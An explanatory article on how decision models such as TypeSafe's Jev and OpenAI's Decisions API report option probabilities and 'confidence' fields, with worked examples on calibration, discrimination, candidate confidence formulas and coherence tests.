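# Model confidence fields, option probabilities and the probability that an action is correct

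## What three numbers can be read from a model's answer?

Software that calls an AI model increasingly gets numbers back with the answer and acts on them. A help desk forwards a ticket when the number is high and leaves it for a person when it is low. A coding tool runs a command or stops to ask, depending on the number. Since September 2026, several companies have released *decision models* for this kind of work. These models answer a developer's fixed questions with choices, scores or probabilities instead of text. Chat models can also be used this way if the developer asks them to include a confidence level.

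Three different quantities have similar names. The first is the value in a response field labelled "confidence". The second is the probability that the model gives to one particular answer. The third is the probability that the action taken based on the answer is correct. Developers usually want the third, but the response does not contain it.

### One ticket

TypeSafe, a San Francisco company, makes a decision model called Jev. *Jev 図解ガイド*, an unofficial illustrated guide in Japanese, reproduces an example from Jev's quickstart documentation. In it, a customer writes that they have been unable to connect an account with the payment firm Stripe for three days, are losing sales and need help urgently. The developer asks which team should handle the message. Jev returns "technical", along with a probability for each team: 0.840 for technical, 0.159 for billing and 0.001 for sales. It also returns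 a field called "confidence", with the value 0.596. Suppose the help-desk software then sends the ticket to the technical team without a person checking it.

Each answer that the developer allows is an *option*. The probabilities of the three options, "technical", "billing" and "sales", sum to one and form the *output distribution*. An option's share of this distribution is its *option probability*, which is 0.840 for "technical".

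The 0.596 is a *confidence field*, and it belongs to the answer as a whole. It matches none of the three option probabilities. A developer who takes it for the chance that "technical" is right has a contradiction on the screen, because the same response puts that option at 0.840. The mix-up has practical consequences: a program that acts on anything from 0.8 upwards would forward this ticket if it read the one number and hold it back if it read the other. (In a decision model the confidence field is normally a *computed confidence*, which a formula derives from the option probabilities.)

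The third quantity, the *action probability*, is the probability that sending this ticket to the technical team is correct, judged by what happens afterwards. An engineer might fix the connection within the hour, or might find that Stripe has blocked the account over an unpaid invoice and pass the ticket to billing. Jev returned its numbers before either could happen, using only the customer's message, the question and the list of teams. To find out how often such routings succeed, somebody has to keep an *outcome label* for each ticket, which is a record of whether the routing was right that does not come from the model.

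A developer may still use 0.840 as an estimate of the action probability, but the response alone cannot show whether it is a good estimate for this help desk and its tickets. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a conference profile otherwise favorable to the product, also says that developers still need to evaluate the accuracy of Jev's decisions on their own application's tasks.

### From scores to a distribution

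Language models do not produce probabilities directly. For each candidate answer the network computes a raw score, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A function called *softmax* then turns the scores into an output distribution. If there are *n* options with scores *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, the probability of option *i* is

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results sum to one.

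Jev's response does not include raw scores, but if its distribution comes from a softmax, scores that would produce it are easy to calculate. One such set is 0 for technical, −1.66 for billing and −6.73 for sales. Their exponentials are 1, 0.190 and 0.0012, which sum to about 1.191. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives back 0.840, 0.159 and 0.001, within rounding. Scores of 10, 8.34 and 3.27 would give the same probabilities, since only the differences between scores matter.

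So the formula compares options with one another. The resulting probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and always sum to one, however badly all the options fit, but they need not match how often each option is correct. *NOT JEV*, an independent experiment that runs small open models in a web browser, computes its direct readout as a softmax over the displayed options alone. The page carries a warning that these scores "are not calibrated confidence".

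### Decision models and their makers

TypeSafe calls Jev a "System One model", after the fast, intuitive System 1 in Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, preferred "decision model", a name he credits to Maggie Appleton. The press now uses both names. A developer sends one "state", which can be any text or structured data, such as the ticket or an order record, and as many questions about it as fit. The model evaluates the questions in parallel and writes no prose.

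There are three types of question. A yes/no question gets the probability of yes. In the Stripe ticket example, Jev returns 0.999 when asked whether the message conveys urgency. TypeSafe calls this type "noul", which its chief executive has confirmed is short for Bernoulli, as in the Bernoulli distribution of a variable with two outcomes.

The answer to a choice question is one option from a list, along with a probability for every option. The question about teams is of this type. The chosen option can win narrowly, and a program that reads only that option will miss how close the result was. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) records a request about a coding agent's proposed force-push to a shared code repository, in which Jev chose "ask" at 0.50 over "block" at 0.49.

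A score question places the state on an ordered scale whose levels the developer has described in words. The answer is the expected level, which is the sum of each level's number times its probability. In another of Jevals' examples, a restaurant review has a probability of 0.69 for level 1 ("mixed") and 0.31 for level 2 ("positive"), so its score is 1 × 0.69 + 2 × 0.31 = 1.31. The Stripe customer's frustration scores 1.035 on a scale where 0 is calm, 1 is unhappy but polite and 2 is furious. That score could come from a distribution almost entirely on level 1 or from an almost even split between calm and furious, so a developer has to look at the level probabilities as well.

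Only two of the three answer types include a confidence field. *A deep dive into Jev, TypeSafe's System One model* (Copes, 2026) gives the exact response format, in which choice and score answers each have a "confidence" field next to their probabilities. A yes/no answer contains only one probability, presumably because that number already determines the whole distribution. Code that looks for "confidence" in every answer will therefore not find it in yes/no answers, and substituting the yes/no probability would mix two different quantities in one variable.

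TypeSafe launched Jev on 15 September 2026, and competitors followed within weeks. OpenAI previewed its Decisions API on 29 September, opened a public beta on 6 October and made it generally available on 22 October (Mynavi News, *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化*, 2026). The API runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna model and offers the same three types, which it calls "predicate", "choice" and "score". According to OpenAI's developer reference, the instructions for a question can include text, images or JSON, a standard format for structured data. Smith's *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (2026) describes Microsoft's competitor, Microsoft-Decision-1, as a model for routing, classification, prioritization, verification and workflow control.

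Tom's Hardware's *Jev-like decision models are flooding the AI market* also lists Fastino's Glide, Cloudflare's Clef, Perplexity's Decider, Amazon's Strands Decider 2B and many open-source projects. Clef and Decider have open weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Tom's Hardware reports that most of these products add layers to an existing small language model, usually a variant of Alibaba's Qwen.

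By late October the field had no single leader. In the week to 21 October, Jev's two models received the most requests of any decision models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. But Liquid's D1 Ultra and Base Lab's Elephant-1 led two public rankings, according to UA.News' *OpenAI opens Decisions API to all customers*, citing TechCrunch.

The makers differ in what they did to the probabilities. TypeSafe trained Jev using a method it calls Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, with the stated aim of making the numbers convey uncertainty honestly. OpenAI reconfigured Luna for speed and cost instead of building a specially calibrated model, and plans specialised training later, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI відкрила новий API*, which also drew on TechCrunch. Two services can therefore return 0.84 in the same format even though their makers prepared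 the probabilities quite differently. Only a comparison with actual outcomes can show whether the preparation worked.

### How a chat model differs

A chat model writes its answer one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Jevals gave Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash a similar ticket, about failed payouts, as an ordinary prompt. The reply named the billing team and gave a short reason, but contained no number. Jev, asked the same thing as a typed question, returned billing at 0.97.

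A developer can get a number from a chat model in two main ways. The first is to read the *token probability*, the probability that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Many providers report it as a logarithm, or "logprob". A logprob of −0.105 corresponds to a probability of 0.90, and values closer to zero mean higher probabilities. An answer usually has several tokens, so the developer has to combine their logprobs. Spotify's *Building Confidence* (2024), an engineering case study, averaged them because a plain sum would have penalised longer answers. The same article cautions that the method behind logprobs varies by provider and that, for many models, nobody outside the provider knows it.

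The second way is to ask for a confidence figure in the prompt, and the model writes one, such as "0.9" or "90%", as part of its text. This is *written confidence* (papers call it verbalized confidence). The figure is made of tokens like the rest of the text, so a written "0.9" has its own token probability, which need not be close to 0.9.

A chat model can also write out a whole probability distribution. *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API*, from the email-security company Abnormal, compares decision models with chat models. The decision models returned a probability for each option, in many cases without generating any tokens, while the chat models had to write every probability as JSON under a strict schema. *NOT JEV* shows visitors both procedures on one model. In one panel, the program reads the model's scores for the options and normalises them. In the other, the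 same model writes its estimate of that distribution token by token. Both results reach the receiving code in the same form, but their probabilities need not match.

### Calibration and discrimination

Whatever its origin, a number can be good in two separate ways.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If Jev gives 0.84 to its chosen team on each of a hundred tickets, and its probabilities are well calibrated, the choice should be right on about 84 of them. *Why model calibration matters and how to achieve it* defines calibrated models as ones whose predictions match real-world probabilities. Tidyverse's *Model Calibration* (2022) similarly states that estimated probabilities should be consistent with what would naturally occur. Calibration is a property of many answers together, so one ticket that reaches the right team neither confirms nor refutes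 a 0.84.

*Discrimination* is how well a number ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its scale. *Confidence Scores*, from the documentation of the software library scio, treats confidence this way under the heading "Only order matters" and allows any real number, or an infinite value, as a score. Such a score can have excellent discrimination, but calibration doesn't apply to it until somebody maps it to a probability.

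The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher number than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. If two right answers have 0.95 and 0.70 and two wrong ones have 0.80 and 0.40, the right answer has the higher number in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, and one no better than chance scores 0.5. Halving all four numbers would change the calibration but not the AUROC.

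The common measure of calibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). The analyst sorts answers into bins by stated probability, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1.0, and in each bin takes the absolute gap between the average stated probability and the share of answers that were right. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, and the best score is zero. The result depends somewhat on where the analyst draws the bins, and opposite errors within a bin can cancel out.

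The *Brier score* needs no bins. For each answer, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the difference; the score is the mean of the squares. Lower is better. It responds to calibration and discrimination at once, which makes it a handy single figure and a poor diagnosis. (With more than two options some papers add up the squares over every option, which gives larger values, so Brier scores from different papers are not always comparable.)

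Suppose a model gives ten answers, each with a stated probability of 0.9, and seven are right. All ten fall in one bin, where the average stated probability is 0.9 and the observed frequency is 0.7, so the ECE is the difference, 0.2. Each right answer contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier score and each wrong one (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 = 2.5, and the mean is 0.25. Stating 0.5 for every answer would also give 0.25. Ten answers are weak evidence of miscalibration, because if the answers are independent, a model whose 0.9 was perfectly calibrated would still get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time.

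If the model had stated 0.7 for every answer, its ECE on these ten answers would be zero and its Brier score would be 0.21. Its AUROC would be 0.5 in both cases because ten identical numbers don't rank the answers, so the developer still couldn't tell which three to distrust.

Suppose the model had given the seven right answers a probability of 0.58 and the three wrong ones 0.52. Its average stated probability would be 0.562, while the share of right answers was 0.7. With all ten answers in one bin, the ECE would be about 0.14, worse than the ideal of zero. But the AUROC would be a perfect 1, and a rule that sent every answer below 0.55 to a person would have caught all three mistakes.

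## How is a confidence field calculated?

Jev's confidence value for choice and score answers "summarizes how concentrated the probabilities are", according to AI Engineer. Probabilities are concentrated when one option has most of the total. The description doesn't include a formula, and several would fit it.

TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to its documentation lists a separate "Confidence" page, which is the first place to look for a definition, ahead of anything inferred from outside. Hume (2026), in *Jev’s Architecture Unmasked*, tried to reconstruct the model by sending it 10,000 API calls. One section title, "Train the distribution, then calculate confidence", implies that the field is calculated after the model has done its work, but Hume calls the whole reconstruction speculative.

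### Five candidate formulas

In the five formulas below, *n* is the number of options, p₁ is the largest option probability and p₂ is the second largest. All five give 1 when one option has all the probability, and all except the first give 0 when every option has the same probability. The worked examples use the Stripe ticket, whose option probabilities are 0.840, 0.159 and 0.001.

The simplest candidate is the *top probability*, p₁, which is 0.840.

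The *rescaled top probability* moves the zero point to a uniform guess, where each option has 1/n:

(p₁ − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n) = (0.840 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.760

The *margin* is the lead over the runner-up, p₁ − p₂, or 0.840 − 0.159 = 0.681.

The fourth candidate uses *entropy*, Claude Shannon's measure of how uncertain a distribution is. As Briggs, in *Entropy*, explains, Shannon measured the surprise of an outcome by the negative logarithm of its probability, so improbable outcomes are more surprising. Entropy is the average surprise:

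H = −[p(1) log p(1) + p(2) log p(2) + … + p(n) log p(n)]

An option with probability zero adds nothing to H. H is largest, at log n, when all the options are equally probable, so dividing by log n puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is then subtracted from 1 so that a higher value means more confidence. With natural logarithms, the ticket's entropy is 0.446 and log 3 is 1.099, which gives 1 − 0.446/1.099 = 0.594.

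The fifth is a *rescaled sum of squares*. If somebody drew a team at random from the distribution, and then drew again, the chance of getting the same team twice would be the sum of the squared probabilities. Here that is 0.7056 + 0.0253 + 0.000001 = 0.7309. A uniform distribution would give 1/n, so the rescaling is the same as before:

(0.7309 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.596

The published value is 0.596. The first three candidates are too far from it for rounding to explain the gap. The sum of squares matches it to all three decimals, and the entropy formula is off by 0.002. But rounding could explain that difference, because the response shows rounded probabilities. If the unrounded ones were 0.8402, 0.1591 and 0.0007, they would round to the same three figures, and the entropy formula would also give 0.596. The sum of squares is therefore the best guess, but one response isn't enough to confirm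 it.

The same response has a second confidence value, 0.842, for the question about the customer's frustration. *Jev 図解ガイド* shows this value and the score of 1.035, but not the probabilities of the three levels, which are needed to test the formulas. Probabilities of about 0.010, 0.945 and 0.045 would give that score and a confidence of about 0.84 by the sum of squares, while probabilities of about 0.002, 0.961 and 0.037 would give the same results by entropy.

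Sample code can mislead anyone trying to infer the formula from it. Copes says that the numbers in the response format he published are illustrative and only the shape is exact. One answer in the sample has probabilities of 0.97, 0.01 and 0.02 and a confidence of 0.95, which is exactly the margin. The score answer, with probabilities of 0, 0.1 and 0.9 and a confidence of 0.86, fits none of the five formulas.

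### OpenAI's 0.95 and 0.93

TuttoTech, an Italian technology site, illustrates OpenAI's Decisions API with a customer who has been charged twice for an order. The model can give the billing department a probability of 0.95 and return a confidence of 0.93. TuttoTech doesn't give a formula or the other departments' probabilities, but these two numbers rule out some candidate formulas.

The sum of squares can't produce 0.93 here. Even if one other option had the remaining 0.05, the sum would be 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and rescaling can only lower it. The entropy formula would need a dozen options or more to produce 0.93. TuttoTech names three departments (billing, shipping and technical support) and adds that OpenAI recommends a fallback such as "other". With those four options, the rescaled top probability is (0.95 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.933, which rounds to 0.93. The margin between the top two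 options would also be 0.93 if the runner-up had 0.02, since 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93.

If both examples are real responses, none of the five formulas explains both Jev's number and OpenAI's, unless OpenAI's question had far more options than TuttoTech describes. This is weak evidence, since TuttoTech's figures might be as illustrative as Copes's. But it is still a good reason not to assume that two services calculate "confidence" the same way because the field appears in the same place.

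### More options, more confidence

Three of the formulas contain *n*, so their results depend on how many options the developer listed, including implausible ones. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) gave Jev 77 options per message, one for each type of request in a public dataset. Suppose two of those options have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the other 75 have zero. The table compares this case with the same split in shorter lists.

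| Formula | 2 options | 3 options | 77 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Rescaled top probability | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Margin | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One minus normalized entropy | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| Rescaled sum of squares | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.51 |

The two leading options have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 in every column. The entropy result rises from 0.03 to 0.85 because its baseline is a uniform guess over the whole list, and narrowing 77 candidates to two removes most of that uncertainty. This describes the distribution fairly, but a developer who has to send the message to one of two teams still has to choose between the same probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

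Jev allows up to 255 options. At that limit, an exact tie between two options would score 0.87 by the entropy formula and about 0.50 by the sum of squares. If those two were the only options, the entropy formula would give the tie a score of 0.

Adding an option to the list can also change the confidence, even if the model gives that option a probability of zero. Suppose the help desk adds "other" to its three teams, Jev gives it a probability of zero, and the other probabilities stay the same. If the field is a rescaled sum of squares, the ticket's confidence rises from 0.596 to 0.641. *Jev 図解ガイド* describes a pattern from TypeSafe's documentation in which a program lets a balance enquiry through at a confidence of 0.6 but asks for confirmation of a money transfer unless the value is above 0.85. With a threshold of 0.6, adding "other" would send this ticket through without human involvement.

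### Which option, and how often right

All five formulas use only the probabilities, regardless of which option each belongs to. If Jev had given 0.840 to billing and 0.159 to technical, the field would still be 0.596, although at most one of those two answers can be the right routing. A probability of zero also raises the result by the same amount whether the option is right or wrong. In Islam's test, the correct option had a probability of exactly zero in 6.2% of the messages, and a concentration formula does not lower the confidence of such an answer.

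Two answers can also have the same top probability and different confidence. Suppose one distribution is 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Confidence based on the sum of squares is 0.28 for the first and 0.16 for the second, and confidence based on entropy is 0.39 and 0.14. Both formulas rank the first higher because only two of its options have any probability. The margin reverses the order, with 0.20 for the first and 0.40 for the second, because the second has no strong runner-up. Each ranking reflects a reasonable way to compare the distributions. But if the probabilities are well calibrated, the two answers deserve equal trust because each is right 60% of the time.

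The answer that is less likely to be right can even get the higher confidence value. A distribution of 0.55, 0.45 and 0 has a sum-of-squares confidence of 0.26, compared with 0.16 for the 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 above. A program that sorts tickets by the field and sends the lowest to a person would send the answer with a 60% chance of being right before the one with a 55% chance. Briggs warns that one-number summaries of a distribution "necessarily strip away information", and here the missing information includes the top option's probability, which the developer wanted.

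For the same reason, ordinary calibration doesn't apply to the confidence field. If Jev's option probabilities were perfectly calibrated, answers like the Stripe one would be right 84% of the time but have a confidence of 0.596. An analyst who compared the field with the share of right answers would wrongly conclude that Jev was badly underconfident.

TypeSafe's documentation, as Islam quotes it, separately lists "a probability for each option, and a confidence value". Islam then reports answers "at confidence 1.0" and "mean stated confidence", and this loose wording makes it easy to confuse the two. Anyone repeating the test would first have to determine which of the two numbers those phrases refer to.

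### Yes/no answers

A yes/no answer from Jev has no confidence field, only the probability of yes. The answer is least certain when that probability is 0.5 and becomes more certain as it approaches 0 or 1. In the failed-payout example from Jevals, Jev also answered whether the customer was asking for a refund. The probability of yes was 0.07, which is a fairly confident "no" because the probability of no was 0.93.

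The developer measures certainty by taking the larger of p and 1 − p. Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can't Write a Sentence* calls this "derived certainty" and describes an engineer's test that used it as a gate at 0.90. Both 0.93 and 0.07 pass this gate, the first as a yes and the second as a no. A program that required p itself to be at least 0.90 would treat the clear "no" as doubtful.

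With two options, derived certainty is the top probability. For the refund question, the other formulas give 0.86 (rescaled top probability and margin, which are equal when there are only two options), 0.74 (sum of squares) and 0.63 (entropy). To compare yes/no answers with choice answers, a developer therefore has to know which formula produces the choice field and apply it to p and 1 − p.

### Ordered scores

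A score answer has two numbers that a program might confuse. The expected level gives the position on the scale, and confidence describes how firmly the model places the item there. AWS's *Score definitions*, for the safety checks in Amazon's Bedrock service, makes a similar distinction. A severity score measures how strongly content matches a harmful category, and AWS states that this score does not measure how sure the underlying model is. The sensitive-information filters return a separate confidence score for that purpose. The Creativity Byte, a newsletter about a tool that grades creative answers, likewise describes a grade calculated as a probability-weighted average, with a confidence column next to it.

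None of the five formulas uses the order of the levels. The restaurant review from Jevals had 0.69 on "mixed" and 0.31 on "positive", two neighboring levels out of four. Its sum-of-squares confidence would be 0.43 and its entropy confidence 0.55. Both values would be the same if the 0.69 were on "negative" and the 0.31 on "glowing", at opposite ends of the scale, although the two likely levels would then be three steps apart instead of one.

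A formula based on variance would distinguish the two reviews. Variance is the average squared distance from the expected level, and its maximum on a four-level scale is 2.25, when half the probability is at each end. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.905 for the actual review and 0.144 for the invented one. The published example doesn't show whether Jev's score confidence takes the order of the levels into account, because 0.842 is also compatible with this formula.

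### Moving code to another provider

Suppose a developer sets a threshold of 0.6 on a confidence field that is a rescaled sum of squares. With three options, reaching 0.6 takes a top probability of about 0.84 or 0.85, depending on how the other two options share the rest. If the company then switches to a provider whose field is the top probability itself, the same code will accept answers with a top probability of only 0.60. If both providers' probabilities were perfectly calibrated, the error rate among answers right at the threshold would rise from about 16% to 40%. The change would cause no program error, and the dashboard would show more tickets handled automatically.

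If the change goes the other way, from a top probability to a measure with lower values, the harm is mostly wasted labor, because a threshold that suited the top probability would hold back many answers that used to pass.

Services that extract data from documents show how far apart the methods behind one field name can be:

- DigiParser processes a document three times with the same model and compares the extracted values field by field, so its number measures agreement between runs. Three runs can agree on the same mistake.
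- Werk24, which reads technical drawings, gives 1.0 to a dimension with nothing to doubt. A value below 0.8 means that the software found at least one concrete reason for doubt, such as a tolerance it could not read. Werk24 adds that scores on other items, such as notes, do not follow this scale yet.
- Box's *confidence level* is an estimate of how likely the extracted value is to be correct, which makes it a claim about accuracy. The definition comes without a formula. Box does not save the scores, so a developer who wants to check the claim later has to store them.
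- Oracle's *FieldValue.confidence* is circular: a value of 0.95 means that the service is 95% confident.

A threshold of 0.8 would mean something different for each method of assigning confidence. According to scio, most methods have no natural scale that even an expert could interpret.

Yes/no answers from Jev lack the confidence field that code written for choice answers checks. In JavaScript, testing whether a missing value is greater than 0.8 gives "false", so that code would send every yes/no answer to a person. If a programmer had made 1 the default for missing values, every yes/no answer would pass.

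A developer can avoid most of this by ignoring the supplied field and applying one formula to the option probabilities, if the service returns all of them, which chat models often don't. The library scorio, which calculates several kinds of confidence from token probabilities, computes entropy over only the 20 most probable tokens at each position when no others are available. The result measures the spread over candidate tokens, which is a different distribution from the one over a help desk's three teams.

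## What is an option's probability a probability of?

Jev's 0.840 for "technical" is the model's probability for the technical team given this message, this wording of the question and this list of three teams. Changing the wording or the list can change the number even when the customer's problem stays the same.

### Changing the list

The list matters because the probabilities of its options must sum to one, even if the correct option is missing. Suppose Stripe has frozen the customer's account until the owner proves their identity. The ticket should go to a compliance team, but the help desk forgot to include that team in the list.

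The table below starts from the raw scores that reproduce Jev's published answer (0 for technical, −1.66 for billing and −6.73 for sales) and adds one option at a time. The added options have invented scores of 1.5 for "compliance", −0.5 for "other" and 0 for "integrations". The table assumes that adding an option doesn't change the existing scores, which may not hold for a real model that reads the whole list.

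| Option | Original list | "Compliance" added | "Other" added | "Integrations" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 0.840 | 0.176 | 0.556 | 0.456 |
| Billing | 0.159 | 0.034 | 0.106 | 0.087 |
| Sales | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Added option | – | 0.790 | 0.337 | 0.456 |

On the original list, the option "technical" has a probability of 0.840 but is wrong. When the list includes "compliance", the probability of "technical" drops to 0.176. Nothing in the original response indicates this.

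When some tickets have no right answer on the list, the chance of a correct routing is a product:

P(right) = P(a listed team is right) × P(the chosen team is right, given that a listed team is)

Suppose 100 tickets each have a top probability of 0.84, but ten of them belong to no listed team. Even if 0.84 is accurate for the other 90, only about 76 of the 100 tickets will be routed correctly, since 0.9 × 0.84 = 0.756.

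Adding "other" partly fixes the problem. Its score in the table is a guess, set lower than the score for "compliance" because a vague label probably fits a message less well than a specific one. "Technical" still has the highest probability, 0.556, but a program with a threshold of 0.6 would now leave the ticket for a person. The meaning of "other" also depends on the rest of the list. Once the developer adds "compliance", "other" no longer includes frozen accounts, so its probabilities before and after the change describe different events.

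Overlapping options cause the opposite problem. Suppose the fault is an ordinary broken connection that either the technical team or a new integrations team could fix. Each team gets 0.456, so the same program would hold the ticket back, although the two acceptable teams have a combined probability of 0.913. Overlap can also change which option ranks first. If technical leads billing by 0.55 to 0.45 and the developer splits technical into two teams that share its probability equally, each gets 0.275 and billing ranks first with 0.45.

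### Do the probabilities fit together?

A yes/no question avoids the competition between options. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) reports that TypeSafe's documentation describes a choice question as relative to its options and a yes/no question as absolute. Jev could therefore give "technical" 0.84 in a choice question and still give a low probability of yes to "Is this a ticket for the technical team?" The two answers needn't conflict if the right team may be missing from the list.

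An option's probability in a choice question should agree with its probability when asked about separately, provided the question guarantees that exactly one option applies. Li and colleagues used this to test whether Jev's probabilities obey the rules of probability, which is called *coherence*. They used 160 items from two public datasets. In 100 items, the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, it had to judge whether medical research passages support a yes, a no or an uncertain answer. For each of an item's three labels, the researchers asked whether the label applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies. They also asked one choice question about all three labels, for a total of ten questions per item. These checks don't require knowing the correct label.

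The probabilities of "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should sum to one. Over 480 such pairs, Jev's sums differed from one by 0.064 on average. Jev's answers also vary slightly between identical requests, but that noise would account for a difference of only about 0.013.

Alibaba's open chat model Qwen3.8-27B did worse on the same pairs. It missed by 0.293 when the researchers read the token probabilities of "yes" and "no", and by 0.122 when the model wrote its probabilities as text. So the size of the inconsistency depends heavily on how the researchers get the probability from the model. With the token readout, Qwen rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 pairs, while Jev accepted both in 31 and rejected both in one. Jev's misses were mostly in uncertain cases. They averaged 0.142 when the probability for the label was within 0.2 of 0.5, and 0.018 when it was at least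 0.4 away.

Jev did less well with all three labels. Exactly one label applies to each item, so the three probabilities should sum to one. When Jev was asked about each label separately, they summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than one on 159 of the 160 items. Jev's yes/no and choice probabilities for the same label also differed by 0.09 on average. A developer who replaces one choice question with a yes/no question per team therefore can't treat the results as a distribution. Rescaling them to sum to one doesn't remove the disagreement with the choice answer, which still averaged 0.096.

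An old betting argument shows why a sum of 1.14 is a fault. Someone who accepted Jev's three numbers as fair prices would pay 1.14 for three tickets, one for each label, that each pay 1 if their label is right. Exactly one ticket pays, so the buyer loses 0.14 whichever label is right. A set of bets with a guaranteed loss is called a *Dutch book*. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured incoherence by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee against a model's forecasts of events built from stock returns. They found substantial incoherence, which irrelevant details in the context could increase tenfold.

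Some of what Li and colleagues measured may also be sensitivity to wording. They used one phrasing for each kind of question, and an earlier audit that they cite found that negating a question changed Jev's answers no more than paraphrasing it did. They also cite an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which a decision model could choose based on an option's name instead of its description. If Jev behaves like that, renaming the "technical" option could change its probability even if the team's description stays the same. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar weakness in common ways of getting confidence from language models. Methods that did well on calibration or discrimination often gave unstable numbers when the prompt changed, or gave confidence that didn't change when the answer did.

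*Rethinking LLM Confidence* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, listed by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) extends the question to confidence estimates for language models in general. Its test, CoherenceBench, rates these estimates on structural coherence, faithfulness and usefulness. One structural rule is that a logically easier question should not get lower confidence. For example, a model should not be less sure that a person was born in France than that they were born in Paris. The models broke this rule 31% of the time. Common fixes that reduced calibration error left the structural violations unchanged.

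Matta and colleagues then trained a model with a penalty for every Dutch book that could be made against it. This improved structural coherence more than training on the Brier score did, including on material unlike the training data. However, the full paper, *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), found that scores bunched at one end of the scale make a model look more consistent than it is. For example, a model that gives everything 0.95 never scores an easier question lower than a harder one, but it may still be badly wrong on hard factual questions.

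Li and colleagues give an even simpler example, a system that answers 1/3 to every "the label is X" and 2/3 to every "the label is not X". Its answers pass all their checks but give no information about any item. So coherence checks can rule out some bad numbers, but they can't establish that 0.84 means an 84% chance of being right.

### When 0.84 means an 84% chance

That requires the top option's probability, p₁, to be calibrated:

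P(chosen option is right | p₁ = p) = p

The equation has to hold for the population the developer will use the model on. *Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026) explains why. Two companies that send the same message, question and options get the same probabilities from Jev, even if their customers differ. Suppose 84% of messages like the Stripe one are technical faults at one help desk, but only 60% at another, where many customers have unpaid invoices. A response of 0.84 is then correct for the first desk and much too high for the second.

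The title of Molas's post claims more than this argument supports. The argument shows that Jev cannot be calibrated for every company at once, but Jev may still be calibrated at a particular desk. A developer can also add local facts, such as the state of the customer's invoices, to Jev's input, so the two companies no longer send the same text. But no amount of training at TypeSafe can guarantee that the equation holds for a population TypeSafe has never seen. In Islam's test on banking messages, answers stated at 0.6 to 0.7 were right only 44% of the time.

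Even where the equation holds, it covers only the chosen option. Suppose 100 tickets all get 0.6 for technical, 0.3 for billing and 0.1 for sales, and 60 turn out to be technical, 10 billing and 30 sales. The top option is calibrated, but billing was right a third as often as stated and sales three times as often. These errors don't affect a program that only forwards tickets to the top team. A program that also sends a copy to the runner-up would pick billing every time and miss the sales tickets, and a calculation of expected costs would be wrong because it uses all three probabilities.

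Pooling can also hide errors in the top option's probability. Suppose 100 tickets have a top probability of 0.8, with 50 routed to technical and 50 to billing. If 45 of the technical routings and 35 of the billing routings are right, 80 of the 100 are right and the pooled calibration is perfect. But accuracy is 90% for technical and 70% for billing. A developer for whom billing mistakes are expensive has to check calibration separately for tickets routed to billing.

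A chat model's option probabilities can be miscalibrated and still help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, studied 15 language models fine-tuned for chat on multiple-choice questions. The largest option probability was consistently miscalibrated, but in models that did well on the questions, it tended to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. More accurate models were better at this ranking, but accuracy did not correlate with calibration error.

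A developer therefore can't expect a more capable chat model to give more accurate probabilities, at least under the kind of fine-tuning Plaut and colleagues examined. Their study predates Jev, which TypeSafe trained specifically for calibration. Plaut and colleagues also showed that a model can improve its results by declining to answer when its top probability is low, and that a small amount of labeled data was enough to choose the cutoff.

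### How often, how true, how likely

So far, "probability" has meant the chance that an answer is true. It can also mean how often the model would give that answer if asked repeatedly, or how often something happens in the world.

If a chat model names Canberra as the capital of Australia in 70 of 100 attempts and Sydney in the other 30, it answers "Canberra" with a frequency of 0.7. Someone who has looked up the capital should still assign Canberra a probability of 1, because the 0.7 describes the model's answers. Before a fair die is rolled, even a perfectly informed person should assign each face a probability of 1/6, because the roll itself is random.

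Chat models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so repeating a request can produce a different answer. Jev's probabilities, by contrast, changed by only 0.012 on average when Li and colleagues repeated their requests. Sending the Stripe ticket 100 times would therefore almost certainly produce "technical" every time, even though Jev gives that option a probability of 0.84.

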